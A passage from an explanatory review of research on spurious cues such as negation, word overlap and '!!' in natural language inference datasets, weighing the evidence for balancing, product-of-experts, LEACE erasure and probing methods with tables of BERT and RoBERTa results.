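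Veitch and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups by label and presence of negation, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. The conditional penalty greatly improved that accuracy but lowered overall accuracy slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. They had predicted this because MNLI's writers received the label before writing the hypothesis.

The experiment is good evidence that the conditional penalty is more useful here, but weak evidence about the direction of causation. As in the invented example with 300 hypotheses, a perfect model satisfies the conditional signature and violates the marginal one, whichever direction the causation runs. Someone who thought the text caused the label could therefore have expected the same result.

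The MNLI experiment also measured accuracy on existing pairs, not responses to edited ones, so it doesn't establish that any model had become invariant to negation. Veitch and colleagues did test edits on their product reviews, which contained meaningless letters. When they swapped the letters, only 1.4% of predictions changed with the conditional penalty, and at best 2.8% changed with the marginal penalty. Those letters don't affect the label, so success with them doesn't imply success with "not".

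### Balancing and reweighting the training data

Another approach is to change the data so that a cue no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues compared overlap with a cue that is certainly irrelevant, "!!" added to the end of hypotheses. It appeared in a quarter of MNLI examples, 90% of them neutral. They then made training sets with and without each cue, in which all three labels were equally common. For overlap, one set had more than 80% of the hypothesis's words in the premise and the other had less than 20%.

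Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large models on one group and tested them on both. The choice of training group hardly affected performance for "!!" but affected it a lot for overlap, where models trained on high-overlap pairs did especially badly on low-overlap entailments. Joshi and colleagues conclude that balancing makes a model's performance invariant to an irrelevant cue but not to a necessary one.

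Their comparison leaves room for a simpler explanation. Adding "!!" to a pair changes nothing else, so the two groups contain the same kinds of sentence, but high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differ in much more than overlap. A model needs a synonym to infer "for the entire week" from "for the whole week", and geography to infer that somebody in northern Canada lives in a cold place. A model trained on one kind of entailment might fail on the other even if overlap had no effect on the label, just as a model trained on telephone conversations might fail on government reports.

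*UNMASK* tried several methods that use its confirmed cues. The most successful on HANS was a version of product of experts, in which a small model learns to predict labels from the cues alone and the main model trains alongside it, so that relearning the cues does less to reduce the training loss. This version also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent and includes an erasure method, which the next part explains.

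| Training | HANS overall | Non-entailments: lexical overlap | Non-entailments: subsequence | Non-entailments: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Product of experts with weighting | 65.0 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Erasure | 57.3 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 34.3 |

The gain of 12.58 points on HANS came with a loss of at most 1.2 points on MNLI. So training can reduce BERT's bias towards entailment, but the model still did worse than guessing on two of the three kinds of non-entailment. The lexical-overlap score also varied by about 18 points depending on the random starting point of training.

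It is less clear that the gain came from identifying overlap as a cue. The researchers ran ordinary product of experts with UNMASK's cues, which scored 63.8% on HANS, and with ten single words chosen by PMI, which scored 60.5%. A list of single words can't express overlap between two texts, yet it produced about 70% of the improvement. That share is uncertain because the word list was tested from only one random starting point. Still, much of the benefit may come from giving less weight to easy examples of any kind.

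A smaller Δp is not always an improvement. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced data reduced the average Δp by 62%, the largest reduction of the four methods compared. But the model's accuracy on neutral pairs with negation, the hardest group, fell from 62% to 38%.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that reweighting SNLI reduced a model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0% and barely affected accuracy. A model that made no errors would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, so it is hard to tell whether the drop in agreement was an improvement.

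### Erasing a cue

Researchers can also try to delete a cue from a model's representation, the list of numbers it computes for a pair before choosing a label. Joshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the cue in RoBERTa's representation, removed the direction the classifier used, and repeated this until the cue was hard to detect.

Removing the overlap cue took around 300 rounds, and accuracy dropped sharply on the group examined, which included non-entailments with high overlap. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. With negation removed, accuracy held up much better than it did for overlap but eventually fell suddenly. Joshi and colleagues argue that a necessary cue combines with other words to determine the label, so removing it also destroys those combinations.

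Erasure may also remove information unrelated to the cue. If each round removes one dimension, as it does when a linear classifier chooses between two answers, 300 rounds remove nearly a third of the representation's 1,024 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions as a comparison would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about overlap.

*UNMASK* used a different method, LEACE, which removes the directions for all the confirmed cues at once. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI. Its accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose, as the table above shows, but its accuracy on HANS entailments fell to 72%. RoBERTa also improved on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, from 80.5% to 94.9%, but its overall HANS score fell from 74.5% to 71.6% because it now misclassified many real entailments. Both models had become less likely to predict entailment, which does not mean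 they had learned to use word order.

According to the rewriting test, BERT did not rely on the eight sentiment cues in the film reviews. If that was right and LEACE removed only those cues, accuracy should hardly have changed, but it fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Either LEACE removed more than the eight cues or the rewriting test missed a real dependence on them. *UNMASK* favours the first explanation, that LEACE destroyed BERT's wider representation of sentiment. LEACE could also have removed more than overlap and negation on MNLI, so the 15-point drop in accuracy there is not good evidence that those cues are necessary.

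### Looking for the cue after retraining

A model might stop misusing a cue but still represent it. To test this, Joshi and colleagues applied four training methods meant to weaken the link between cue and label, then measured how easily a linear classifier could detect the cue in the model's representation. They report a compression score, which is higher when the classifier allows a shorter record of where the cue occurs.

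| Training method | Negation | Overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced sample | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss (less weight on examples the cue predicts well) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group-DRO (more weight on the worst group) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Negation and overlap remained at least as easy to detect as before. This fits the view that both are necessary, because a model can't distinguish "good" from "not good" without detecting the "not". Joshi and colleagues say that "!!" became harder to detect. That is clearly true for the balanced sample and Group-DRO, but product of experts made only a small difference, and the score rose slightly with debiased focal loss. After every method, the classifier could still detect "!!" at least 97.7% of the time.

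The pattern was cleaner in artificial symbol sequences, where the experimenters could control how strongly the cue predicted the label. A cue that affected the label stayed easy to detect even when it no longer predicted the label by itself, while an irrelevant cue became harder to detect as its association with the label weakened. In real models, an irrelevant cue can apparently stay easy to detect for other reasons. For example, "!!" always has the same form and position, so it is easy to detect whether or not the model uses it.
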